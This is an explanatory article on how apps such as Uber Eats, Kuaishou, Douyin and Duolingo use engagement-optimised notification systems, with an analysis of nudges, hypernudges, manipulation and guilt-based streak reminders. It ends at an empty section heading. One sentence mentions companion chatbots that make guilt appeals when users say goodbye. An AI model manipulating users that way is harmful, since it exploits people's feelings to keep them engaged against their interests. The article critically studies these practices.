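# AI systems that prompt people to keep using an app, and the problem of optimising for engagement

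## How an app decides when to prompt a user

A prompt is a message that an app sends unasked to bring a person back or keep them there. A notification is a prompt that arrives outside the app, on the phone's screen or by email. Shops, games, language courses, social networks and chatbots all use prompts. Uber Eats, a food-delivery service, introduced marketing notifications in March 2020 and was sending billions a month by the end of that year, according to Uber (2022). At that volume, staff write the texts, or templates that software fills in, and a machine-learning system chooses who receives which one and when.

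Deciding when to prompt a user involves a lot of guessing. *Push Notifications*, an overview of published systems, contrasts a person who types a search, and so has shown what they want, with a person whose phone buzzes while they are doing something else. A bad guess can annoy users into switching notifications off, and the company then loses that way of reaching them, often for good.

### One prompt, step by step

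Uber Eats is a good first example because Uber has described every stage of its process. Its marketing, city and product teams used to send messages separately, sometimes within minutes of each other, and some messages directed customers to restaurants that were closed. To fix this, Uber built a single system that queues all the messages meant for a customer and schedules them.

The schedule starts from a log of the customer's orders, by weekday and mealtime, and their responses to earlier notifications. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, keeps a more detailed record. In *TIM*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2024) divide the day into equal slots and store, for each slot of each past day, how many notifications a person received and clicked, how long they were active and how many videos they watched.

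A model uses the log to predict how a user will respond to a message. Uber's model estimates the chance that a customer will order within 24 hours if a given message arrives at a given hour. Kuaishou's model estimates the chance of a click in each slot. It also helps to predict what the user would do without a message. Meta (2022) identifies Instagram users who would probably see the content anyway and sends them fewer notifications.

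The system also checks which messages apply to a given person at a given time. A discount may have expired, or a restaurant may be closed. Duolingo, a language app, has reminder templates that suit only users with a streak, a displayed count of the consecutive days they have used the app.

Then the system picks the time and the text. The predicted chance of an order if message i goes out at time t is s(i,t), and the decision x(i,t) is 1 to send and 0 to hold back. Uber's software looks for the schedule with the largest total of s(i,t) × x(i,t) that stays within set limits, such as two messages a day. In an invented example, message A has a 5% chance of producing an order at lunch and 4% at dinner, while message B has 4% at lunch and 1% at dinner. Sending the strongest message first puts A at lunch and B at dinner, for a total of 6 points. The better schedule sends B at lunch and A at dinner,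 for a total of 8.

Kuaishou gives each user a daily quota of notifications and spreads it across time slots in proportion to the predicted clicks. If the quota is six and three slots have click chances of 1%, 2% and 3%, the system plans one message for the first slot, two for the second and three for the third. Whenever an occasion for a message comes up, the system subtracts the number already sent from the number planned by that minute and uses the difference as the probability of sending. Halfway through the third slot, the planned total is 4.5 messages, so if four have gone out, the probability of sending another is one half.

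Before sending a scheduled message, Uber checks, among other things, whether enough couriers are working, and suppresses the message if they are not. Otherwise it sends the message and logs whether an order followed. Uber trains its model on that history, so whether a user responds to a message affects later schedules.

*A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese short-video app, that also sets the time of its own next check on each user. One model chooses that time, and a second decides at the check whether to send a prompt. A small filter discards weak candidates early and blocks prompts for some minutes after the last one, or after the person has just used the app. Outside events, such as a followed creator going live, can also start the process. By evening, the second model has become more likely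 to send a prompt to a habitual user who has not opened the app that day, but less likely to send one to a light user, because it would probably have no effect.

ByteDance trains both models on a score, r⁺ − λr⁻, summed over the day. Here r⁺ is a reward when the person becomes active on the app, r⁻ is a penalty when the person disables notifications, and λ sets how heavily the penalty weighs. Engineers can change λ while the system runs, without retraining it. The score does not count annoyance unless the person disables notifications.

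### What companies count

Engagement is measured use of a product, such as visits, minutes, messages or lessons. The usual figures include daily active users and retention. For example, an invented piano-practice app has 20,000 registered users, and 2,500 different people open it one Monday. It has 2,500 daily active users that day, since someone who opens the app nine times still counts once. Of the 1,000 people who installed it the Monday before, 400 came back the next day and 150 came back a week after installing, so day-1 retention is 40% and day-7 retention is 15%.

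To find out whether a reminder works better at noon or at seven in the evening, the company runs an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares the results. Ten thousand people get each reminder, and the next day 1,200 of the noon group and 1,300 of the evening group open the app. Because the assignment was random, the groups should be alike in everything else, so the extra 100 people are a fair estimate of the later hour's effect. If the hour made no difference, chance would still produce a gap that wide about one time in thirty. Choosing how long to run such a test is a separate problem, and *Online activity prediction via generalized Indian buffet process models* (2025) approaches it by forecasting participation from a short pilot.

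A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and adjusts its choices as results come in, balancing trying different options against using the best one so far. Given three reminder texts, it begins by sending all of them. If the third brings back 15 of every 100 people who receive it and the others bring back 12 and 9, the algorithm sends the third to most users but still sends the others occasionally, in case the early results were a fluke.

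Real gains are far smaller than in the piano example. When Yang and colleagues compared their timing method with notifications spread evenly over the day, daily active users rose by 0.1%. Watch time rose by 0.066%, which could have been due to chance. *SWIM* (2026) reports a seven-day test of a new way to rank videos in Kuaishou's main feed, which raised time in the app by 0.351% and seven-day retention by 0.048%. Kuaishou has more than 400 million daily users who spend over two hours a day on it, so 0.351% is about 25 seconds per person per day, and 0.1% of its users is 400,000 people. At that scale, it is worth running many tests and keeping the changes that raise engagement. Choosing designs, messages or model behaviour by how much they raise engagement is called engagement optimisation.

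### Why use stands in for benefit

Companies could ask people whether a product does them good, but logs of behaviour have practical advantages. *What and How long* (Tian, Zhou and Pelleg, 2021) sorts the ways of measuring engagement into questionnaires and interviews, physical measures such as eye-tracking and heart rate, and logs. Answers to questions are subjective, and physical measures work only for small numbers of interactions. Logs cost almost nothing by comparison, and the paper's dataset held 1.3 million events from some 12,000 people in a single week. Logs also give results quickly. Uber knows within a day whether an order followed a prompt, while the makers of the piano app would need a year to find out who had learned to play. Use is also closely tied to revenue, because people who come back see more advertisements or buy more.

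How much someone uses an app is some indication of whether it helps them. Someone who never opens a piano app learns nothing from it, and research on search engines and recommendation has treated time spent on a result as a sign of satisfaction. But Tian and colleagues warn against applying this to whole apps, where a longer stay does not directly mean a satisfied user. People check the weather in seconds and play games for an hour, and they stay longer in the evening because they have the time.

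Engagement may be a fairly good measure of benefit across all visits but a poor one for the visits that prompts add, because people would not have made those visits unprompted. The piano app's users mostly open it to practise, but a reminder at eleven at night might add people who play one easy scale to clear the alert and then close the app. Those visits still raise the number of daily active users, and an algorithm rewarded for visits will send more reminders at eleven.

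O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), working at Twitter, point out that a system which optimises only for the immediate response will always send a notification, because the harm from sending too many comes later. The usual remedy is to optimise over a longer period and to count some bad outcomes. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) recommends three layers of measurement: first clicks, purchases and return visits, then "guardrails" such as opt-outs, mutes and complaints, and then retention over 7 and 30 days. It would treat the guardrails as hard limits, which is stricter than Douyin's adjustable λ.

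These changes give users fewer bad notifications, but their success is still measured by whether people stay reachable and keep coming back. The two actions Twitter counted as positive feedback were logging on and choosing to receive notifications. Kuaishou's team wanted the rate at which users switched notifications off to stay level "to ensure user satisfaction", but a person may leave them on for messages from friends and resent the rest. In the 14-day test at Douyin, active days rose by 0.28% and the number of people revoking permission fell by 1.9%. The new system also cut the share of users receiving more than 30 notifications a day by 9.3% and the share receiving none by 4.1%. Zhang and colleagues count both shifts as progress. The drop in revoked permissions suggests less irritation, but the test did not measure whether the extra days on Douyin were worth anything to users.

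### Nudges and hypernudges

Whether such a message is acceptable depends partly on how it influences the person. The mildest term for this kind of influence is "nudge", which the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that predictably changes people's behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentives". Thaler and Sunstein's stock example is a cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the cake.

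An ordinary nudge, such as the layout of a cafeteria counter, is the same for every customer. Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, argues that data changes the character of the technique, and compares a speed hump with the navigation in Google Maps. Neither forces the driver to do anything, but the hump slows an ambulance as much as a speeding car, while Google Maps works out a new route when a driver ignores its advice. A hypernudge is a nudge of this second type, which software keeps adjusting in response to the person's behaviour and to patterns across all users. The company also receives this data and can use it elsewhere. Yeung stresses that one change at Facebook can affect millions of people at once, whereas a hump affects a car or two at a time, and doubts that privacy notices and consent boxes are an adequate check on this. The prompting systems of Uber, Kuaishou and Douyin all fit Yeung's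 description of a hypernudge.

A "dark pattern" is a design that steers users into acts that serve the provider against the users' interests or intentions. Eßmeyer, Gunawan and colleagues, in *Bridge Over Troubled Water*, describe dark patterns as designs that force or misguide people into interactions they might later regret. They add that researchers disagree about the name, and that some prefer "deceptive design" because they think "dark" should not be a synonym for "bad".

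### Two accounts of manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement instead of informing it. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) treats hidden influence as the distinguishing feature of manipulation. Persuasion appeals openly to a person's capacity to decide, and coercion removes every acceptable option but one, but in both cases the person knows what is happening. A manipulator interferes with a person's decision without their knowledge, so they cannot properly explain afterwards why they acted. Strictly, manipulation has happened only if it worked, which outsiders can seldom establish. The paper therefore concentrates on manipulative practices, which are hidden, exploit some weakness in how people decide, and are more worrying the more closely they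 target an individual.

They apply this to messages that Uber sent to drivers who were about to log off, such as one telling a driver they were $10 short of making $330. The target is arbitrary, and the message plays on how much people like reaching goals. They still judge the message to be pressure rather than manipulation, because the driver can see what Uber wants. They would call it manipulation if Uber secretly timed the messages for days when a driver's bills were due.

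Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden. One counterexample is a father who stops his daughter's trip to New York by repeatedly telling her how terrified her parents will be. She knows what he is doing and cancels anyway. Susser and colleagues discuss this type of case and deny that it is manipulation. They argue that if she could not resist, he coerced her, and if she could, she acted on bad reasons. Klenk replies that, on their view, a trick stops being manipulation as soon as the victim sees through it. Whether the victim was manipulated would then depend on how alert she was, and the natural policy would be to educate users and leave the senders alone.

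According to Klenk, a person manipulates someone when they aim to get them to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals to them any reasons there may be to do so. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness and later indifference. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) explains that the new term avoids suggesting that manipulators are lazy or do not plan. The later version also suits software because it does not require a human intention, since one can check whether revealing reasons is part of the method's function.

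### One reminder, three wordings

Suppose a woman installed the piano app to learn one piece by June, and has not opened it for four days. The company has three reminders in stock:

- "You wanted this piece ready by June. Tonight's page takes ten minutes."
- "Four days without practice. We thought you meant it this time."
- "Three people you follow are practising right now."

The third is true. The system sends it at 11 p.m. because her history shows that she responds to news of other people when she is up late and alone.

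All three messages are nudges by Thaler and Sunstein's definition, whatever their wording, because she can ignore any of them without being charged. Yeung's distinction depends on whether the app adapts its prompts to her responses, not on how they are worded. If every user gets the first text at seven o'clock, it resembles the speed hump. If the app tries a new text and hour each time she fails to respond, even the friendly first message is part of a hypernudge.

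Susser and colleagues would not call the first message manipulative. Nor would they call the second manipulative, given their reasoning about guilt trips, though they allow that a practice can be objectionable on other grounds. The third is manipulative on their account because she sees the message but does not know why it came at that hour. That verdict could change, since they accept that people need only a rough understanding of why an influence is there. If everybody came to assume that apps time their messages to lonely evenings, the third reminder's influence would no longer be hidden, but the reminder would be hardly any better.

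For Klenk, whether a message is manipulative would depend on why the company chose it. If the company sends the first text because it reminds her of her own reason for practising, there is no manipulation. If a bandit algorithm sends the same text because it brought back the most people last week, there is, because the company would have sent the second text had it scored better and so was indifferent to whether she saw a reason. By this test, a system that selects messages purely by engagement manipulates with all three. Klenk applies much the same test to notifications from Headspace, a meditation app, asking whether the designers chose them to show users a reason to meditate or to raise engagement no matter what.

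An obvious objection is that this definition of manipulation is too broad, since it would cover much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this but denies that manipulation is wrong by definition; parents manipulate small children, often rightly. For prompts, the broad definition is probably more useful, because a company's selection rule is written in code that outsiders can in principle inspect, while it is nearly impossible to establish what a given user was aware of when a prompt arrived. But calling a prompt manipulative in this sense doesn't settle whether the company did anything wrong, which depends on how the message affected the user.

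Compulsion is different from manipulation. A person uses an app compulsively when they would, on reflection, prefer to stop or cut down but find it hard to. Susser and colleagues describe someone who should not drink and whose friends openly parade fine martinis in front of them. The drinker struggles and gives in, but has been tempted rather than manipulated. An app can likewise keep people using it against their better judgement without hiding any of its methods. Usage logs alone cannot reveal compulsion, because they record a visit the same way whether or not the person was glad of it. Eßmeyer and colleagues cite research by Mildner and Savino that found a mismatch between how satisfied people said they were with social media and how they used it.

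### Five questions for any prompt

A system's label matters less than a few facts about it, which five questions can reveal. Uber Eats is a test case for these questions.

1. **What is the system rewarded for?** At Uber Eats, an order within 24 hours of the message.
2. **What triggers the message?** A team at Uber adds an offer to the customer's queue, and the software finds the hour at which an order is likeliest. The customer has not asked for anything.
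3. **What does the message appeal to?** Mostly appetite and price. Other apps appeal to a goal the user has set, to guilt, to the fear of losing a streak, or to company.
4. **What does refusing cost?** A glance at the phone, and perhaps a discount. Refusal costs more where an app takes away something the user has built up over months.
5. **What benefit to the user did anyone measure?** Uber reports fewer opt-outs and more relevant notifications, without figures for either. It does not report whether customers were glad, a day later, that they had ordered.

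## Duolingo's algorithm for choosing daily reminders

Duolingo sends its reminders to people who signed up to learn a language, so the company and its users share more of an aim than Uber Eats and its customers do. In *A Sleeping, Recovering Bandit Algorithm for Optimizing Recurring Notifications*, a paper for the data-mining conference KDD, Duolingo researchers Yancey and Settles (2020) explained how the app chose the wording of those reminders.

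Duolingo had a pool of reminder templates, which it had improved through years of A/B tests. Each day the software picked one at random from those that suited the user. Yancey and Settles replaced the random pick with a bandit algorithm, which chooses only the text of the reminder and has no option to send nothing.

The reward for a reminder is 1 if the user completes a lesson within two hours and 0 otherwise, whereas Uber allows 24 hours for an order. A shorter window makes it more likely that the reminder contributed to the result, but any reminder that reaches someone at half past six will still get a reward of 1 if that person always practises at seven.

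Duolingo's engineers analysed about 200 million reminders sent over roughly five weeks to find out which texts worked, according to *Hi, it's Duo* (2020), the company's plain-language account of the project. Duolingo has released the data, which record each reminder's template and whether a lesson followed.

"Sleeping" and "recovering" in the paper's title refer to two problems that reminders pose for an ordinary bandit algorithm. A bandit algorithm chooses among options called "arms", after the slot machine known as a one-armed bandit. An arm is sleeping when it is unavailable, as a streak reminder is for a user without a streak. A recovering arm is less effective just after use and regains its effect over time.

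### Messages with different audiences

Many people with long streaks will do their lesson whatever reminder they get. Simply ranking messages by the share of reminders that led to a lesson would therefore overrate a template that only these people can receive.

In an invented example, Duolingo sends 600 reminders to users with a streak and 600 to users without one. "Ready to practise?" and "Five minutes of Spanish?" suit everyone, while "Keep your streak" suits only streak holders. The software chooses with equal probability among all three messages for streak holders and between the two general ones for everyone else. Streak holders complete a lesson 40% of the time after a general message and 38% after the streak message. The other users complete one 5% of the time.

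"Keep your streak" goes out 200 times and leads to 76 lessons (38%). "Ready to practise?" goes out 500 times and leads to 95 lessons (19%). Among people who can receive the streak message, it works slightly less well than "Ready to practise?", even though its overall rate is twice as high.

Yancey and Settles compare each message with the alternatives for the same users. Let μ⁺ be the average reward when a user could have received the message and did, and μ⁻ the average when the user could have received it but got a different one. The score is the relative difference between them:

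s = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) / μ⁻

For the streak message, that is (38 − 40) / 40, or −5%. Dividing by μ⁻ puts messages for keen users on the same scale as messages for occasional users.

The formula still scores "Ready to practise?" too low. Streak holders are less likely than other users to get it, because they have three possible messages instead of two. They therefore make up a larger share of the users who received another message, which raises that group's average to 24.4% and gives "Ready to practise?" a score of −22%.

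Importance weighting corrects this. If the software had a probability p of sending the message to a given user, a reminder that used the message counts 1/p times, and a reminder that used another counts 1/(1 − p) times. For "Ready to practise?", a reminder to a streak holder counts three times if it used the message and one and a half times if it did not. A reminder to a user without a streak counts twice either way. The reminders with the message and those without it then represent the same mix of 600 streak holders and 600 others. Their averages become 22.5% and 22.0%, and the score becomes +2.3%.

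| Message | Raw average | Score without weights | Score with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Keep your streak" | 38% | −5% | −5% |
| "Ready to practise?" | 19% | −22% | +2.3% |

The best text also depends on the course. Duolingo found that "Time for [language]" did very well with people learning Chinese but was usually not the best choice for people learning English.

A positive score means only that a message did better than the other reminders. The algorithm never compares sending a reminder with sending none, so its scores cannot be used to work out how many of the lessons users would have done anyway.

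### Scores from small samples

A new template has little data, so its first score is mostly luck. If 13% of reminders lead to a lesson and a template has gone out 500 times, chance alone will typically push its measured result about 12% above or below its true level. Real differences between templates are much smaller. Two of the relative differences in the paper are +1.48% and −0.37%.

Yancey and Settles therefore use shrinkage, which pulls a score towards a neutral value, and pulls harder when the score is based on fewer reminders. A common textbook version multiplies the score by v / (v + e), where v is the variance of the true scores across templates and e is the variance due to chance. If true scores typically differ by 1% and chance adds an error of 12%, the multiplier is 1 / (1 + 144), and an apparent advantage of 10% shrinks to 0.07%. After a million reminders, the error falls to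 about 0.26%, and the template keeps 94% of its measured score. Without such a correction, the algorithm could choose a template with a lucky start over better ones until it had more data.

### The novelty effect

Duolingo's engineers suspected that a reminder works best the first time a person sees it and less well when repeated. Data from the 200 million reminders confirmed this, which Duolingo calls the "novelty effect". An ordinary bandit algorithm handles this effect badly because it keeps sending the same message once it has found the best one.

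Pike-Burke and Grunewalder (2019), in *Recovering Bandits*, had studied the general problem, in which the reward from an option depends on how long ago it was last used. They point out that a good method has to plan ahead, since using an option today lowers its value tomorrow. A later paper, *Offline Planning and Online Learning Under Recovering Rewards*, does this by giving each option its own fixed interval, like a rota. Duolingo's solution is simpler. It subtracts a penalty from the score of any message the user has seen recently:

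s* = s − γ × 0.5^(d/h)

Here d is the number of days since the user last saw the message, γ is the penalty immediately afterwards, and h is the number of days the penalty takes to halve. Yancey and Settles set γ at 0.017 and h at 15. The penalty is therefore 1.7 percentage points at first, 0.85 after 15 days and about 0.43 after 30. A message the user has never seen has no penalty.

Duolingo uses the same curve to model how learners forget words. For vocabulary, the curve is meant to help bring a word back before the learner forgets it, whereas the reminder algorithm waits for the learner's memory of a message to fade.

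The initial penalty is larger than the stronger message's 1.48% advantage, so on a given day, how recently a user saw a message can matter more than its wording. The penalty applies only to repeats of the same template, so if a user gets one text about their streak on Monday and a differently worded one on Tuesday, the formula treats the second as new. *Push Notifications* argues that people also tire of repeated appeals to the same motive, and that Duolingo avoids this by alternating between streaks, league rankings, friends, badges and prizes.

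### Choosing a message

The algorithm does not automatically send the message with the highest adjusted score. It uses a formula called softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of message i = e^(s*ᵢ/τ) / (the sum of e^(s*/τ) over all messages that suit the user)

The constant τ, or temperature, controls how strongly the algorithm favours high scores. With a very small τ, it would nearly always send the highest-scoring message, and with a very large one, it would choose almost at random. Yancey and Settles use 0.0025, so a message that scores a quarter of a percentage point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be sent.

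Suppose a user can receive only two messages, and the messages' scores are the relative differences reported in the paper. Message G scores 0.0148 (+1.48%), and the user saw it yesterday. Message A scores −0.0037 (−0.37%), and the user has never seen it.

1. G's penalty is 0.017 × 0.5^(1/15), or 0.0162, which brings its score down to −0.0014. A keeps its score of −0.0037.
2. G still leads by 0.0023. Dividing by τ gives 0.91, and e^0.91 is about 2.5.
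3. G is therefore about two and a half times as likely as A, and the algorithm sends it with a probability of 71%.

If the user had last seen G 15 days ago, the penalty would be 0.0085 and G would lead by exactly 0.01. Dividing that lead by τ gives 4, and e⁴ is about 55, so the probability of sending G would rise to 98%.

Avoiding repetition depends largely on having a large pool of messages. G has a 71% chance of being sent again the next day because A is the only alternative. If the user could instead receive any of ten unseen messages as weak as A, G's probability would be 20% the day after it was sent and 85% after 15 days.

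Because softmax gives every message a known probability, the software can apply importance weighting to the new results.

### What the tests found

Because the old system chose reminders at random, Duolingo could also use its log to estimate how a different rule would have performed. In the example with two messages, random choice sends G 50% of the time and the new rule sends it 71% of the time. The estimate would therefore count each logged reminder with G 1.42 times and each one with A 0.58 times.

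In the offline tests, choosing reminders at random gave an average reward of 0.1295, meaning that about 13 in 100 reminders led to a lesson within two hours. The full method gave 0.1320, a relative gain of 1.9%, or two to three extra lessons per thousand reminders. Reusing the last message the user had received lowered the average reward by 0.5%.

Duolingo then ran a two-week A/B test on live users. The control group still got reminders picked at random from the pool, which was already good after years of testing. With the new algorithm, daily active users rose by 0.5% and completed lessons by 0.4%. Day-7 retention rose by 2.0% among new users. The 0.2% rise among existing users was not statistically significant. Five months later, the algorithm had a 2.5% advantage over a holdout, a group of users Duolingo had kept off it for comparison.

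Daily users rose by much less than the 1.9% gain in the offline test, probably in part because some of the extra lessons would have happened later the same day. A reminder that moves a lesson from 9 p.m. to 7 p.m. can earn a reward without adding a daily user. Many people also practise every day regardless of the text they receive.

The difference between new and existing users fits this explanation. New users had created their account less than 48 hours before their first reminder in the test. They had no habit yet, so the wording had more chance to make a difference. If 300 out of 1,000 of them would have come back on day 7 anyway, a 2% rise means six more. The effect per person is small, but Duolingo said tens of thousands of new learners returned to their lessons.

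Both groups in the A/B test received reminders, so all these figures measure the effect of choosing better reminder texts, not the effect of sending reminders rather than sending none.

### What Duolingo left unmeasured

The test measured daily users, lessons and return visits. It did not measure whether people learned more, found the reminders annoying, later regretted the time they spent, or switched notifications off. The five-month result gives some reassurance about notifications, because the group using the algorithm would probably have fallen behind the holdout if the new texts had driven many people to mute the app and leave. But a user who found the messages unpleasant and kept practising would still count as a success.

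In *Duo, the Push, and the Bandits*, Vicki, a machine-learning engineer who was learning Italian on the app, defends the reminders by arguing that people who stop practising a language forget it quickly, so Duolingo and the learner both want the learner to come back. Vicki also points out that the algorithm needed a lot of infrastructure for a small gain, and doubts that machine learning contributes as much as this shared goal does.

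The argument is a good reason to want some kind of reminder. It is a weaker defence of this algorithm, which picks texts purely by the response they get. Klenk counts that kind of selection as manipulation. The argument also assumes that the extra lessons teach people something, which a count of completed lessons cannot show.

According to Duolingo's *Shareholder letter Q1 2026* (2026), the app has added a session at the end of each unit that checks whether the user has mastered the material. The company uses the results to improve its courses. It could also use them to test whether people who respond to a given reminder go on to pass.

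### How the reminders have changed since 2020

Most of what is public about the later system comes from interviews, job advertisements and former staff, and is less precise than the 2020 paper. The measures of success are similar to the paper's. In a May job advertisement, *Senior Product Manager, Notifications* (2026), Duolingo sought someone to improve "conversion, click-through rate, and opt-in" while balancing reach and "experience guardrails". Opt-in, the willingness to receive notifications at all, was missing from the 2020 results. Duolingo does not specify the guardrails, so it is unclear whether they include any direct measure of annoyance.

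The company as a whole also puts engagement first. In its annual report for 2025, Duolingo says it runs thousands of A/B tests to optimise each feature "for maximum engagement". Its main measure is daily active users, and it wants 100 million of them in 2028. It had 56.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo daily active users reach 58.7 million as retention hits record 84%* (2026) gives a more recent figure of 58.7 million. A 0.5% gain would add almost 300,000 daily users. Duolingo also uses bandit algorithms to balance revenue against retention, according to another of its job advertisements, *Staff AI Research Engineer*.

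People still write reminders, and the notifications manager works with product writers as well as machine-learning staff. But the May job advertisement lists "template generation" as relevant experience, which may mean software now drafts some of the texts. Many reminders are written in the voice of a cartoon character, such as Duo the owl. Jorge Mazal, Duolingo's former head of product development, says the characters add variety, which should help against the novelty effect.

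Duolingo also tests wording separately by language. Neowin's *Duolingo is now mixing A/B testing and copy testing* describes a request for permission to send notifications that stressed the link between notifications and users' learning goals. This request raised opt-ins by 8% among German users compared with the standard one, but a similar approach made no difference among Spanish-speaking users.

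Jackson Shuttleworth, who manages Duolingo's retention team, explained the timing of its reminders on a podcast in December 2024, Lenny's Newsletter's *Behind the product*. The app sends the main practice reminder 23 and a half hours after the user's last practice, as quoted in Lenny Distilled's *Behind the product*. Someone who practised at six yesterday gets a reminder at half past five today. Under a literal reading of this rule, anyone who responded at once would get the reminder half an hour earlier each day, so the software presumably corrects for that. If the user still hasn't practised late in the evening, a second notification warns that their streak is about to end. Podcasts Distilled's *Behind the product* gives 10 p.m. as an example.

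Duolingo used to let users choose the time of their reminder. According to *Push Notifications*, it stopped because people missed reminders at the times they had picked. Podcasts Distilled reports that timing based on behaviour worked better, which presumably means that more people practised. The new rule probably suits users who picked eight in the morning out of optimism. But it overrides a reasonable request from users who picked that time to keep their evenings free, and an extra lesson from them still counts as a success.

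Some of the strongest evidence on how many notifications to send comes from *Duolingo* (Hansen, 2025), a career summary by the notifications team's former engineering lead. In one experiment, the team spaced non-urgent notifications at least 30 minutes apart. Daily active users rose substantially, and the total number of notifications fell. In another, the app stopped sending certain notifications to people who had already extended their streak that day. This removed more than 11 million notifications a day, about one for every four daily users at the time, and added a record number of daily active users for a single experiment.

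Hansen does not give the size of either gain or explain why sending less worked. The most likely explanation is that unnecessary messages have delayed harmful effects, which O'Brien and colleagues described at Twitter. The 2020 algorithm could not have produced either improvement, because it could only replace one message with another. Both changes were clearly good for users, and Duolingo found them while trying to increase engagement.

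*Push Notifications* gives the limit as two notifications a day. Shuttleworth mentions two for the streak alone, and the app also sends notifications about leagues, prizes and friends, so the limit may apply only to some types of notification.

Duolingo stops sending reminders to people who keep ignoring them. It first sends a last message saying that the reminders will stop. In Reach Capital's *Product Lessons From Duolingo's Former Chief Product Officer, Jorge Mazal* (2023), Mazal says the reminders stop after a user has been away for about a week. *Notes from Duolingo Founder No Priors Interview*, a summary of an interview with the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, gives five days. Growth Talent's *Cem Kansu on how Duolingo built a $500M business being unhinged* quotes Kansu, a product executive at the company, as saying "a few days". Duolingo may have changed the number over time or may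 vary it between users. Mazal says the app also sends fewer notifications about individual features, such as leaderboards, to people who do not use them.

The rule applies to phone reminders. Mazal says these are mainly for keeping current users, and that Duolingo relied more on email to win back people who had left. Someone who ignores the app may therefore keep getting its emails. In Growth Dives' *Duolingo's 6-step reactivation experience*, a reviewer who had stopped using the app counted 13 notifications and emails over nine days in 2025. Duolingo had earlier sent the same reviewer a series of emails, sometimes two a day, and eventually paused them when the reviewer did not respond.

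## Streaks and guilt in Duolingo's messages

Mazal writes in *How Duolingo reignited user growth* that the first big win from the company's work on streaks was the "streak-saver", a late-evening warning to people whose streak is about to end. It offers the same short lesson as the day's main reminder, but by ten at night, people who ignore it risk losing their streak.

### How the price of a missed day rises

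Duolingo explains on its blog that a streak motivates people in two ways. At first they enjoy watching it grow. Going from two days to three makes a streak 50% longer, while going from 200 to 201 adds only 0.5%. Once the novelty wears off, the company relies on loss aversion, the tendency to dislike losing something more than one would enjoy gaining it. Lenny Distilled quotes Shuttleworth, the retention manager, as saying that the change happens at about seven days.

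People therefore lose more by refusing a prompt the longer they have used the app. A person who skips a lesson after 300 days loses a count that would take another 300 days to rebuild. But they have forgotten almost nothing, and Duolingo itself says that losing a streak doesn't mean losing the knowledge.

A streak can also greatly understate how much someone has practised. Someone with a 99% chance of practising on any given day has about a 2.6% chance (0.99^365) of getting through a year without a gap. They could practise on 361 days of the year and still end it with a streak of four days.

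### Freezes, wagers and repairs

A streak freeze covers one missed day, and users can hold two at a time. A screen shown on the company's blog offers a refill for 400 gems, the app's currency, with the words "Protect your 3 day streak!" If the person in the example always refills both freezes, only three missed days in a row will break the streak, and the chance of that within a year is below one in a thousand.

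Daily active users rose by 0.38% when Duolingo raised the limit on streak freezes to two, even though the second freeze let people miss another day without losing their streak. According to Podcasts Distilled, Shuttleworth's principle is that a streak should "bend, not break", because people whose streak breaks may leave for good. But he would give new users more flexibility than people with long streaks. That makes sense for retention, since beginners have little to come back for, but it is harder to justify to someone who falls ill after two years of study and has the most to lose.

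Other features add to the consequences of missing a day. In a streak wager, a user bets in-app currency on keeping the streak going, so a user who misses a day loses the bet as well as the streak. The fan newsletter duoplanet describes friend streaks, in which a user can build a shared streak with up to five friends, so a missed day also affects someone else.

After a break, a user could buy a streak repair. Until June 2026, that and the freeze were the only ways to keep a streak despite a missed day, according to Bang Premier's *Duolingo finally reveals 'most requested feature'*. That June, Duolingo ran Streak Revival, a month-long event that let anyone who had once lost a streak of at least 30 days restore their longest one by completing three lessons in one sitting. This cost no gems or money, according to Android Authority's *Duolingo is giving users a rare opportunity* (2026). Bozena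 Pajak, Duolingo's head of learning science, told MARKETECH APAC that the event let people resume "without feeling like they've lost all the progress and momentum".

According to *Duolingo’s soft quarterly revenue outlook overshadows stronger user growth forecast* (Sriram, 2026), Duolingo credited the event with bringing back millions of inactive users. This fits the idea that broken streaks keep people away, although a well-publicised event would have brought some of them back anyway. The event also showed that Duolingo decides what users lose by missing a day, and that it can at any time reverse the loss its late-evening notification warns about.

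### The crying owl and the last reminder

Duolingo's messages also use guilt to persuade people to return, showing the company's mascot, Duo the owl, in tears. Cursor's *Guilt-tripped by an owl*, a column in a Dutch university magazine, complains that Duolingo ran A/B tests to find the most effective way to use the crying owl. The columnist, who was living in Norway, received reminders at least once a day to practise Norwegian, and half-jokingly describes using the app as an addiction. Abouelatta's *Which Duolingo retention experiments made habit loops stronger?* lists, among the company's 2022 experiments, a phone widget whose owl changes mood when the user skips lessons. The widget stays on the home screen, so it can make people feel guilty without a notification.

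A cartoon owl's tears give the user no additional reason to practise, because the owl cannot feel disappointed the way a friend who loses a shared streak might.

Duolingo's last message to an absent user, which begins "These reminders don't seem to be working", is harder to judge. The reminders do stop after it, so a person who has lost interest doesn't have to change any settings to be left alone. But according to *Notes from Duolingo Founder No Priors Interview*, the message is also very good at bringing people back, because it makes them feel that Duolingo has given up on them. Some companion chatbots make a similar appeal when a user says goodbye.

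Duolingo has not published figures for this message, so it is unclear how much of its effect comes from guilt. Some people may return because they learn that the reminders are ending and still want them. Duolingo could separate the two effects with an A/B test against a neutral version, such as "We have paused your reminders, and you can turn them back on in settings". If the neutral version brought back fewer people, the difference would show how many return because of the reproachful wording. If there were no difference, Duolingo could drop that wording without losing returning users.

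In *Teaching or Manipulating?*, Castro and Valença (2025) reviewed Duolingo's visual design and interactions for fair and deceptive patterns, with particular attention to children's rights. They credit the app with a clear interface but classify its "excessive notifications and emotionally charged visuals" as manipulative. Their review is qualitative and does not measure how these features affect users. The concern about children is still reasonable, since a seven-year-old is probably less able than an adult to ignore a picture of a crying owl.

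### What a broken streak does to people

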